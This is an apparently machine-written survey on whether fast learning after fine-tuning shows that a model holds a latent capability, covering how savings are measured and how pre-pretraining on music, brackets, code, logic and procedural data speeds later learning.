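# General learning speed as a confound when fine-tuning savings are used to detect latent capabilities

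## Learning speed as evidence of a hidden capability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers usually train language models in stages. *Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of text, code or other data. *Fine-tuning* trains the same model further on examples of one task. *Training from scratch* means skipping pretraining and training a network of the same design on the task alone, starting from random weights.

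Pretrained models usually need far fewer examples to learn a task than models trained from scratch. A natural explanation is that the ability was already in the weights and the examples only brought it out. Researchers call such an ability, which the model has but does not ordinarily show, a *latent capability*. Fine-tuning can bring out a latent capability (*elicitation*) or create a new capability (*teaching*), and the kind of training does not settle which has happened. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out, fine-tuning on good demonstrations can transmit behaviour the model would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may only amplify behaviour it already had.

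People who test models for dangerous abilities care whether a capability is latent or absent. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that users and researchers have elicited latent capabilities from models many times, in some cases long after release. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent capability, whereas teaching it from nothing takes more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. They add that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can get exactly the same score before fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore needs evidence beyond the score, and learning speed is an obvious candidate.

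However, a network can also learn a task quickly because pretraining has changed its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16 if the rule is doubling, or with 14 if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. The change in bias can help even with tasks that are absent from the pretraining data. Training on artificial data such as strings of brackets, for instance, can speed up how quickly a network later learns human language.

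### From relearned lists to the Codex paper

The savings measure comes from the psychology of memory. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he learned lists of nonsense syllables, relearned them after a delay, and recorded the share of the original effort that he saved. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of someone who first needs 25 repetitions and later needs 20, a saving of 20%. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before the real experiment because people get faster at learning such lists just by getting used to the procedure, as *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) explains.

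Ebbinghaus knew he had once learned each list and wanted to know how much remained. Research on machine unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a model, starts from a similar position. *UNO* (2025), for example, compares how fast an image generator relearns an erased class with how fast a model retrained without that class learns it. Inferring a latent capability is harder because the investigator doesn't know whether the model ever had it.

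Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an influential statement of that inference in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub. They wanted to distinguish a model that cannot write correct code from one that can but does not. They proposed calling a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, although it is capable of outputting A and of telling when the user wants A and when B. They defined "capable" as having the capacity for a task, possibly a latent one, and offered two sufficient conditions. One is that the model is capable of some other task known to require the ability in question. The other is that people can get the model to perform the task with better prompts, through "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used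 in pre-training", through surgery on the network, or through any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".

The clause on fine-tuning sets a lenient standard because it compares the size of the fine-tuning set with that of the pretraining data. A million examples are few next to a modern pretraining corpus, yet they may be enough to teach a simple task to a network with random weights. The closing words about harnessing latent capabilities fix this only if they apply to the whole list, and an evaluator must then know whether fine-tuning elicited or taught the capability before applying the condition. If they apply only to the last item, a small fine-tuning set is enough by itself, whatever happened inside the network. Chen and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their definition had various problems. In their own test, Codex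 wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even alongside an instruction to write correct code. They assumed that fine-tuning could easily make the model detect such an instruction, but did not run the fine-tuning.

Later work relies on the same inference. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. It reached 57.1% on AIME, a hard American competition, where earlier fine-tuned models had reached 6.5% with about a hundred times as much data. They concluded that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. However, they compared fine-tuned models with each other, not with a network trained from scratch. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* extends the idea to most post-training. It acknowledges that post-training can also teach, and that the hardest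 part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

Donoway and colleagues explain simply why a latent capability should make learning fast. Suppose a model already contains eight procedures, and training only has to select the one the task requires. Three bits of information are enough to identify it, and one or a few well-chosen examples may supply them. A network with random weights has to learn the procedure first. But an inductive bias that rules out most of the wrong rules also leaves few candidates, even when the network cannot yet carry out any of them.

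### How to calculate savings

*Savings* are the share of examples that a pretrained model spares, compared with training from scratch to the same performance:

S = 1 − n(pretrained) / n(scratch)

Here n is the number of examples each model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a network needs 100,000 examples from scratch and a pretrained one needs 20,000, then S = 1 − 0.2 = 80%, and the pretrained model needs a fifth of the data. In general, pretraining reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − S), so savings of 50% mean a factor of 2, 95% a factor of 20 and 99% a factor of 100. Because large savings are close together on the percentage scale, the factor is often the better number to look at.

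Savings of this size are ordinary. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of models that predict the forces between atoms, cites two cases in which fine-tuned models at least matched training from scratch. In one, they used 10–20% of the data for two systems, one of copper and hydrogen and one of titanium, aluminium and vanadium, a saving of 80–90%. In the other, they used 2–10% for gold surfaces, a saving of 90–98%. Researchers can't train a model at every dataset size, so they have to estimate results for the sizes in between. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether small language models can learn to handle problems involving zero, takes the accuracy that a language-pretrained model reached with a given number of examples, then interpolates on a logarithmic scale to estimate how many examples a model without that pretraining would need to match it.

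Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the same thing in another form. They pretrained models on text, fine-tuned them on an amount D(F) of Python code, and asked how much additional Python, D(T), a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to do equally well. In these terms S = D(T) / (D(F) + D(T)). For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D(T) was about a thousand times D(F), which makes S about 99.9%. When fine-tuning data was scarce, a power law fitted their results well:

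D(T) = k × D(F)^α × N^β

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. For the step from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The factor by which pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data is therefore inversely proportional to D(F) to the power 0.82. Ten times as much Python cuts the factor to less than a sixth, from 1,000 to about 150. As a percentage of fine-tuning data saved, this is a drop from 99.9% to 99.3%, which a reader could easily miss.

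### Why the threshold and the unit matter

More data means better performance, so the shrinking factor also means that two people can compare the same pair of models at different performance thresholds and report different savings. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) provides an example. It compares object detectors trained on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 labelled photographs, either from random weights or after pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The scores below are average precision, a measure of how accurately a detector finds and outlines objects.

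| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

With the threshold at 40, the pretrained detector reaches it on the 180,000-step schedule and the detector trained from scratch reaches it on the 360,000-step schedule, so savings are 50%. At 40.5, savings are 25%. At 41.2, only the detector trained from scratch reaches the threshold, so savings are undefined, though the final gap between the detectors is only 0.2 points and matters little. Chen and colleagues similarly found that starting Codex from a pretrained GPT model sped up training without improving the final result, perhaps because there was so much code to train on. In the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, the smallest models did worse on the largest Python datasets if they had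 first trained on text, so savings there are negative.

A high threshold can also make savings look very large. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) tests a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. The pretrained version reached 86.1% accuracy. The same network trained from scratch reached 71.2% after 20 passes through the data and 76.0% after 100. The number of passes it would need to reach any threshold between 76% and 86% is unknown and may be infinite, so an evaluator who picks a threshold in that range could report savings as close to 100% as the training budget allows.

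The choice of unit changes the measured savings at least as much. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) counted training steps up to a fixed fraction of the best performance. Fine-tuning took 1,151 steps on average and training from scratch took 19,531, a factor of 17, or savings of 94%. But both kinds of model made repeated passes through the same datasets, so the savings were zero when counted in distinct labelled images.

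Measuring savings also requires choosing whether to count pretraining. In one comparison by He and colleagues, the detector trained from scratch made about 72 passes through COCO and the fine-tuned one about 24, so fine-tuning cut the number of images processed, counting repeats, by two thirds. If the 128 million from ImageNet pretraining are included, the fine-tuned detector processed about fifteen times as many images as the other. Measured in pixels, the two totals are nearly equal, because the COCO images are much larger. For detecting latent capabilities, it makes sense to leave pretraining out, since the evaluator wants to know what the finished weights contain, not how much training produced them.

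Learning speed in language models is often measured in either examples or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An example may be a one-word label or a long solution. Ye and colleagues selected their 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates, and each came with a detailed chain of reasoning, so the count leaves out much of the help the model received.

Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. They record the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, which equals the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples from each recorded loss and add up the differences. The total, *excess description length*, estimates how much usable information the model took from the data. An answer that the model could already predict adds almost nothing,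 however long it is. Donoway and colleagues also advise scoring only the answer itself, because models learn the required format early and that gain can look like progress on the task. Using this measure, *Bits That Count* found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in some cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted the weights that training may change, and found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

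Savings does not measure how much capability a model has, whichever of these units is used. Murre and Chessa point out that the sizes of two savings scores are comparable only if learning is linear, with each unit of study adding the same amount. Ebbinghaus's data fit that assumption well, but training curves like those in the table rise steeply and then flatten, so savings of 80% do not mean twice the prior ability that savings of 40% would.

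### The confound as a question of likelihoods

Suppose now that an evaluator has fixed the threshold and the unit and finds savings of 80% on some dangerous task. Part of this may be *general savings*, which would appear on many unrelated tasks whatever capability the evaluator was testing for. What is left after subtracting them is *specific savings*. How strongly the raw 80% supports a latent capability depends on two likelihoods: how often models with the capability show such savings, and how often models without it do. By Bayes' rule,

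odds after the test = odds before the test × P(savings | capability) / P(savings | no capability)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 95% of models with a latent capability show savings of 80% or more, and an evaluator starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to have the capability. If 60% of models without the capability also show savings that large, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and observing such savings raises the probability to only about 61%. If just 5% of models without the capability show them, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 95%. An evaluator who started at 10% would end at about 15% in the first case and 68% in the second.

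Almost all of the difference comes from the models that lack the capability. Even if every capable model showed the savings, the 61% would rise only to 62.5%. Slow learning is informative in both cases. With the same invented figures and even odds, a model that fails to show the savings has an 11% chance of having the capability in the first case and a 5% chance in the second.

Published results do not yet fix the second likelihood, that of seeing savings when the capability is absent, and some support both general and specific explanations of the savings. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning pretrained models of heart signals saved data on all six tasks tested. These included a structural heart disease task some way from the pretraining data, which looks like a general effect, but the savings were largest on the task closest to pretraining, as specific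 knowledge would predict. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication in operator notation beforehand cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100, and that its learning then looked like elicitation. They take this as evidence that the measure separates latent capabilities from absent ones. It also means that related training can be enough to produce the signature, so an evaluator needs to know how distant that training can be. Subtracting the savings that a model shows on comparable tasks it cannot already know would lower the second likelihood. How much it needs to fall depends on how much pretraining speeds up the learning of things it never covered.

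## Learning language faster after music, code or artificial languages

Language is a good test of whether pretraining speeds up learning of material it didn't cover. Researchers first train a network on data without words, such as piano music or strings of brackets, then switch to ordinary text and measure how well or how quickly the network learns it. The network cannot have learned Spanish from piano music, so any benefit must come from something more general. It is harder to say how general, because music, code and brackets all share some structure with sentences.

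### Spanish after piano music

This line of work began with *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020). Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a running memory, on many kinds of data. They then froze the LSTM weights, which hold what the network has learned about how tokens relate to each other. They trained only the word embeddings, the table that turns each word into a list of numbers, on Spanish. The network could therefore learn what individual Spanish words are like, but no new way of connecting them. They also numbered each language's words separately, so even a word spelled the same in English and Spanish looked different to the network.

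They scored the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were picking from 100 equally likely words.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally frequent | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Paired brackets without nesting | 170 |
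| Java code | 139 |
| Japanese | 108 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Models trained first on music reached roughly half the perplexity on human language of models trained first on random words, even though the music data had only 310 distinct symbols and less than a quarter as many tokens. Models trained first on Java code did better still, with under 10 million tokens of code. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had removed the programmers' comments from the code to keep out English and Spanish.

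The two bracket corpora were used to test which kind of structure helps. An influential theory holds that the core of the human language faculty is recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind. Nested brackets are recursive, since the bracket that opened last must close first. In the control corpus, each symbol appears twice, a certain distance apart, and pairs can cross each other instead of nesting. The control helped just as much, so recursion was enough to help but was not necessary. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky suggest that an ability to look back for one relevant earlier token may be just as useful.

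The control also differs from the random words with Spanish frequencies in only one way: every word has a partner. That change lowered perplexity from 493 to 170. But the control still contained information about Spanish, because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky drew the distances between partners from real distances between grammatically linked words in Spanish sentences. The nested brackets used Spanish word frequencies but got their distances from a simple rule. The music used neither Spanish frequencies nor Spanish distances, so its result is the least confounded by Spanish, though it is also the weakest of the three.

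These figures are final scores for networks with most of their weights frozen. They do not measure savings, which would be how many fewer Spanish examples a network needs after training on music when all its weights can change.

### Brackets before web text

Later work used transformers, the networks behind current language models, which can draw directly on any earlier token. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on artificial languages, then on English, Japanese or Basque. Training first on crossing brackets helped most, followed by nested brackets, then random tokens in which every block of ten appears twice, and finally random tokens without repetition. The order was the same in all three human languages. Making 1% of the brackets in a nested corpus cross lowered perplexity by about 5 points on average. Human languages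 also have crossing links. In Swiss German, for example, a series of nouns can come before the series of verbs they belong to.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, called the extra stage *pre-pretraining*: a short period of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. They proposed that a helpful artificial language needs two properties. It should have hierarchical structure like that of natural language, and a transformer should be able to learn its rule well enough to apply it to strings longer than those it trained on. They compared four languages:

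- **1-Dyck** has one type of bracket, correctly nested, as in `((()))`.
- **k-Dyck** has several types of bracket, still correctly nested, as in `([{}])`.
- **k-Shuffle Dyck** has several types that may cross, provided that every bracket closes, as in `([{])}`.
- **ww** is a random string followed by an exact copy, as in `123123`.

According to the theoretical results they rely on, 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck have both properties. k-Dyck is hierarchical but harder for a transformer to learn reliably, and ww has neither property.

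Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on each language, then for 10,000 steps on about 665 million tokens of web text. To express the benefit, they borrowed a measure from economics, the *marginal rate of substitution*, which here is the number of text steps that one step of artificial data replaces. Suppose a model reaches some loss after 10,000 steps of text alone, and another reaches the same loss after 500 steps of brackets and 6,000 of text. The 500 bracket steps have replaced 4,000 text steps, so the rate is

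(10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8

In this example, savings are 40% if only the text counts and 35% if the bracket steps count too. The measured results below are each for the best length of pre-pretraining that Hu and colleagues found. Lower loss is better.

| Data before the web text | Final loss on web text | Text steps replaced per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.780 | – |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 3.01 |
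| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| ww | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | −6.60 |
| More web text | 3.754 | 6.65 |

The effect also appeared in a model with a billion weights. After about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, it needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached with 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens and a rate of 17.3.

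Training on random strings made later learning worse, so not all prior training helps. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that matched its frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but didn't follow its rule. The closer imitations helped more, but all of them helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, so surface statistics cannot account for its full benefit.

As the bracket stage got longer, loss on text fell and then rose again. The best length was 500 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and about 1,000 for k-Dyck. Longer training presumably made the models better at brackets, so the savings did not always increase with how well a model knew the earlier material.

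The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against crediting the brackets. Hu and colleagues ran a control in which the first 500 steps used more web text from the same source. Each of those steps replaced 6.65 later ones, almost as many as a step of k-Shuffle Dyck did. One step of web text can hardly contain more than six times as much about web text as another, so part of the effect must come from training in two stages, each of which starts with a low learning rate (the size of the changes training makes to the weights) and raises it gradually. Two stages were not enough by themselves, since the random strings had them too and did harm. Still, the content of the brackets looks far more valuable when they are compared only with no first stage than when they are compared with the text control. The loss with k-Shuffle Dyck was 0.013 lower than with that control, a difference slightly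 smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Grammar, or looking back?

Bracket sequences contain no words or facts about the world, but they have some structure in common with grammar. In "the lawyer that the man hired resigned", the model has to connect "lawyer" with "resigned" across another noun and verb, much as it connects an opening bracket with its partner. Hu and colleagues therefore expected pre-pretraining to improve grammar in particular. They tested this with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 71.8% after k-Shuffle Dyck and to 71.9% after k-Dyck, while the extra web text left it at 71.0%.

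That gain is small, given that the score without pre-pretraining varied by 1.1 points between runs. The result was clearer on a second test, which measures how well a model predicts a list of nouns when the list appears again later in a passage. k-Shuffle Dyck reduced loss on this test from 3.393 to 3.297, a drop several times the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the network and found that some of the attention components formed on brackets were still used for text.

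*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) repeated both tests on a larger scale. It covered twelve combinations of model size (500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion weights) and training data (four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics). k-Shuffle Dyck raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the combinations. Grammaticality also rose in nine, but only one gain was larger than its own fluctuation during training. Recall of the repeated list improved in all twelve, and the improvement exceeded the fluctuation in seven.

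Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the brackets teach models to retrieve a specific item from far back in a sequence. The benchmarks that improved most consistently fit this account, since their answers depend on an earlier passage. If they are right, the bracket data and the target shared a single operation that text needs very often, which is closer to a general aid than to a piece of English grammar. An extra stage of plain text made little difference in their experiments, unlike in those of Hu and colleagues, so the benefit does seem to come from the brackets. One possible reason for the different results is that Hu and colleagues processed only 32 sequences per step, compared with 512 for Yamaguchi and colleagues, and smaller batches make training noisier.

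One 3-billion-weight model scored 62.3 after training on the brackets and then on 63 billion tokens of ordinary data, while its counterpart without brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion. That is a saving of at least 25% of the ordinary data. With 7 billion weights, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but still positive at every checkpoint. The gain also depended on the data used in later training. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the web text from one mixture and left only code and mathematics, the average gain on the same benchmarks fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. An evaluator therefore cannot measure general savings once for a set of weights and subtract the same amount everywhere.

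*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. Models with 336 million weights were trained on k-Shuffle Dyck, an artificial bracket language, in addition to a fixed amount of web text. The extra stage helped when the text amounted to 50 or 100 million tokens. By a billion tokens the advantage had disappeared, provided that models with and without this stage both started from better-chosen random weights. When total computation was fixed instead, so that training on brackets left less for text, plain text always did at least as well on loss, even when the model had to reread the same 100 million tokens. A larger model trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from brackets on either loss or general benchmarks.

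This conflicts with Hu and colleagues, who inferred from rates above 1 that swapping some text for brackets was a good use of computation. It is also hard to reconcile with the results for models with 3 and 7 billion weights, though Yamaguchi and colleagues did not try different starting weights. It is still unclear whether brackets help when text is plentiful.

The dispute about computation matters less for detecting latent capabilities, because savings there don't count the computation used in the earlier stage. The relevant experiments are those with scarce text, where the benefit remained even with the better starting weights. This fits the power law of Hernandez and colleagues, in which pretraining multiplies the value of later data most when there is little of it. Fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller than 50 million tokens, so if the pattern extends to fine-tuning, evaluators work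 in the range where general savings are largest.

### Music and logic

Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, returned to piano music with very small transformers. The smallest had about 33,000 weights. That count must leave out most of its table of English tokens, which alone needs some 800,000. Nomura trained the models on recordings of classical performances, written out as sequences of notes with their timing, length and loudness, then transferred the internal weights to an English model and reset the token table to random numbers.

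Immediately after the switch from music to English, perplexity was around 50,000, which is what guessing among the model's 50,257 tokens would give. Training on music had given the model no measurable ability in English, but the model still learned English faster. After three passes through a sample of Wikipedia, perplexity averaged 373 with prior music training and 423 without, a reduction of 11.8%. The music-trained model had already reached 407 after two passes, so it needed at least a third fewer training steps to reach 423. An evaluator would expect the same pattern, a score at chance followed by rapid improvement, from a model with a latent capability.

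Music contains no English words or grammar, but its themes return after a gap, sometimes in altered form. In Nomura's smallest model, 89.5% of the attention went to positions more than eight tokens back, which fits the idea that a way of attending to earlier tokens transfers from music to language. The quality of the music did not seem essential. Tunes from a simple program that repeated, shifted and varied short motifs reduced perplexity by 12.2%, as much as the work of professional pianists did, though matching it took three times as much data.

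Adding a stage of English poetry between the music and the prose raised the improvement to 17.5%. Poetry is English text, so this larger figure is weak evidence about the effect of unrelated training. Nomura also found that the three-stage sequence did 5.0% better than a model that trained on prose for longer, at supposedly equal computation. However, the matched total of about 14,600 batches covers only the poetry and the prose and leaves out the music.

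In another test, models with about 400,000 weights trained until perplexity improved by less than 2.5% per pass. Those with music and poetry finished 5.5% ahead on average. Nomura interprets this as a permanent advantage that longer training on text cannot overcome, but the stopping rule is too loose to establish that, because a few more passes, each improving perplexity by just under 2.5%, could close the gap.

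Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model on formal logic before web text. They collected 247 rules of inference and used them to generate chains of reasoning written entirely in symbols. In one problem, the premises are "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F", and the goal is "Q or P". The model had to predict the next step of each derivation. It had 254 million weights and trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these problems, then about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. As in Nomura's experiment, the token table was reinitialized when training switched to the second stage.

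The model that began with logic reached an average of 80% on 17 simple language tasks with 36 billion fewer text tokens than an ordinary model. It finished at 87.4%, against 77.3% for the ordinary model and 80.3% for one that had begun with brackets. The tasks covered string manipulation, the forms of words, reading comprehension, and combinations of simpler skills. Derivations plausibly train some of these skills directly, since each step involves copying symbols and substituting one for another. But they cannot have taught the forms of English words, which was one of the areas where logic helped most. This gain is harder to explain by overlap between source and target than any other gain from wordless data described here.

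It also rests on a single training run per condition. Cheng and colleagues kept only those tasks on which at least one of the models with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which could have dropped tasks on which only the ordinary model did well. The figure of 36 billion tokens also depends on that 80% threshold. The ordinary model ended below 80%, so either it had reached 80% earlier and slipped back, or 36 billion is a minimum set by the end of the run. The head start from the same first stage can also look large on one measure and negligible on another. On perplexity the same models hardly differed, with logic and brackets both improving it by just under 1%, and all of the models levelled off at around 80% on BLiMP.

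### Code and language

Computer code is the most important case in practice, because developers routinely include it in pretraining. It is also the hardest to interpret, since code files contain comments in ordinary language unless researchers remove them, and even then the names of variables and functions are often English words.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran an early controlled comparison in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They pretrained models with 374 million weights on mixtures of web text and code, leaving the comments in the code. In one series, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0 to 90%. In another, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half of the data.

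After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on tasks that require recombining familiar parts. In one task, the model turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formal notation that looks much like a function call. Pretraining on more code improved accuracy on sentences with unfamiliar structures. From no code to all code, the fitted trend rose 14.7 percentage points when code replaced text and 16.5 points when code was added to a fixed amount of text. Models with more code were mostly no better at balancing brackets, so the improvement came from putting the right words in the right roles rather than from knowing the general format of the answers, with their brackets and named arguments.

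Training on code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, which overlaps with code because programs are full of numbers and calculations. But as the share of code rose, accuracy fell on tasks that required the models to turn active sentences into passive ones, identify the shared meaning of word parts or answer general knowledge questions. Some of these declines appeared even when the amount of text stayed the same. A general boost to learning would not produce this pattern. Code seems to make models better at giving answers with formal structure and somewhat worse at giving others.

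Petty and colleagues also found that the share of code did not meaningfully affect how fine-tuning progressed. On the formal-notation tasks, every model reached 100% accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind, and the models differed only on unfamiliar combinations. Earlier training can thus change which rule a model learns without changing how fast it masters the examples, and measuring savings on familiar examples would miss that change.

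Later experiments tested which features of code matter. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports 3,331 fine-tuning runs across five model families and ten programming languages. Disrupting the code's structure consistently lowered performance, most of all on mathematics and programming. Models still performed surprisingly well with corrupted code, apparently by using statistical regularities that the corruption left intact. The models were already pretrained and had probably seen plenty of code, so the runs cannot cleanly show whether fine-tuning gave them a new aid to learning or revived an old one.

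Stern and colleagues trained new models on code first and web text afterwards. At equal computation, starting with code never led to significantly lower loss on text. The models also began to lose their skill at code as soon as the text stage started, even though code and web text share many tokens through comments and variable names. At the smallest budget, spending 1% of the computation on code raised the score on a set of 22 general benchmarks from 0.088 to 0.104, but spending the same 1% on a different collection of web text raised it to 0.106.

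## Learning faster after data produced by simple algorithms

*Procedural data* is the output of an explicit algorithm, such as one that sorts a list or matches brackets. A short computer program can generate it without the English names and comments found in code files or the composers' habits reflected in piano music. The bracket languages of Hu and colleagues are one example. Researchers have since tested whether many other kinds speed up the learning of code, mathematics, photographs and molecules as well as language.

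### Turning a rule into training data

To make procedural data, a program draws some random symbols, applies a rule to them and writes down the result. The network then learns to predict the result. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used ten such rules. In these three examples, the network has to predict what comes after the vertical bar:

- Sorting: `3 1 2 | 1 2 3`
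- Removing repeats (the "set" task): `1 2 2 | 1 2`
- Tracking a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be taken: `1 2 3 P | 2 1`. The numbers go onto the pile one by one, P removes the top one, and the answer lists what is left from the top down.

Another of their rules is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once depending on their neighbours. In the automaton Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 stays 1 unless both of its neighbours are also 1. If the row wraps around at the ends, `00010` becomes `00110`, then `01110`, then `11010`. The network takes one row as input and predicts the next.

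A few lines of code specify everything in such data except the random draws. No amount of it could teach a network when a war began or which chemicals react, because neither the code nor the random draws depend on such facts. The meanings of the symbols don't carry over either, because Jiang and colleagues reset the token embeddings to random numbers when they switched from procedural data to text or code.

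Procedural data can still teach a network skills. To close a bracket correctly, for example, a network has to find the matching opening bracket, and finding earlier symbols is useful in almost any text. So if a network learns faster after training on procedural data, the cause could be a skill that the new task also needs, but it can't be remembered facts.

### Different data for different skills

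Jiang and colleagues began with tiny two-layer networks that represented each token with 16 numbers. They trained each network on one kind of procedural data and then on a test task. In the recall task, known as needle-in-a-haystack, the network reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and is then shown one of the markers again and must output its value. Networks that started from random weights reached 11.3% accuracy, while those first trained on nested brackets of four types reached 98.3%.

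Both figures come after 10 million recall examples, so the networks trained from scratch had plenty of practice. An evaluator might describe recall as a latent capability of the bracket-trained network, which would be partly right because matching brackets needs a similar kind of lookup. But the same bracket training made the networks worse at addition and sorting. The table shows average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

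| First training data | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Crossing brackets, 4 types | 7.3 | 54.5 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Set | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
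| Best data for the task, shuffled | 10.3 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 69.9 |

In reversed addition, numbers are written backwards so the network can carry digits in the order it writes them. Some of the averages are over runs with very different results, especially those for reversed addition from random weights and for recall after stack data.

Only nested brackets of 16 types beat the first row in every column. If procedural data simply made networks better learners, every row except the last would have done so. Nested brackets of four types follow the same rule, yet addition was 35 points lower after them. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, a shorter account of some of these experiments, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they cannot explain from first principles why particular data helps particular skills. An evaluator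 who estimated general savings from a single unrelated task could therefore get a large positive number, a negative one or roughly zero, depending on the task.

The recall results also complicate Yamaguchi and colleagues' view that crossing brackets help language models by teaching retrieval. In the tiny networks, nested brackets greatly improved retrieval, while crossing brackets left average recall between 7.3% and 18.6%, depending on the number of types. Networks this small may be unable to learn crossing brackets in a useful way, or the retrieval that language requires may differ from looking up a marker in a list.

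The last row of the table is a control, for which Jiang and colleagues took the most helpful data for each task and shuffled the symbols within each sequence. The networks saw each symbol as often as before but could no longer learn the rule, and the benefit disappeared. So extra training alone is not enough to produce the benefit.

### The same loss with less text, code and mathematics

The next experiments used networks with 124 million weights and three kinds of ordinary data: web text, Python code with its comments, and school-style mathematics problems. Adding about 2 million procedural tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the ordinary data, was enough to beat pretraining on ordinary data alone for all three kinds. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much ordinary data the networks given procedural data needed to match the loss of a network trained on all the ordinary data and no procedural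 data.

| Ordinary data | Full amount | Procedural tokens | Share needed for equal loss | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% | 45% |
| Code | 1.0 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% | 33% |
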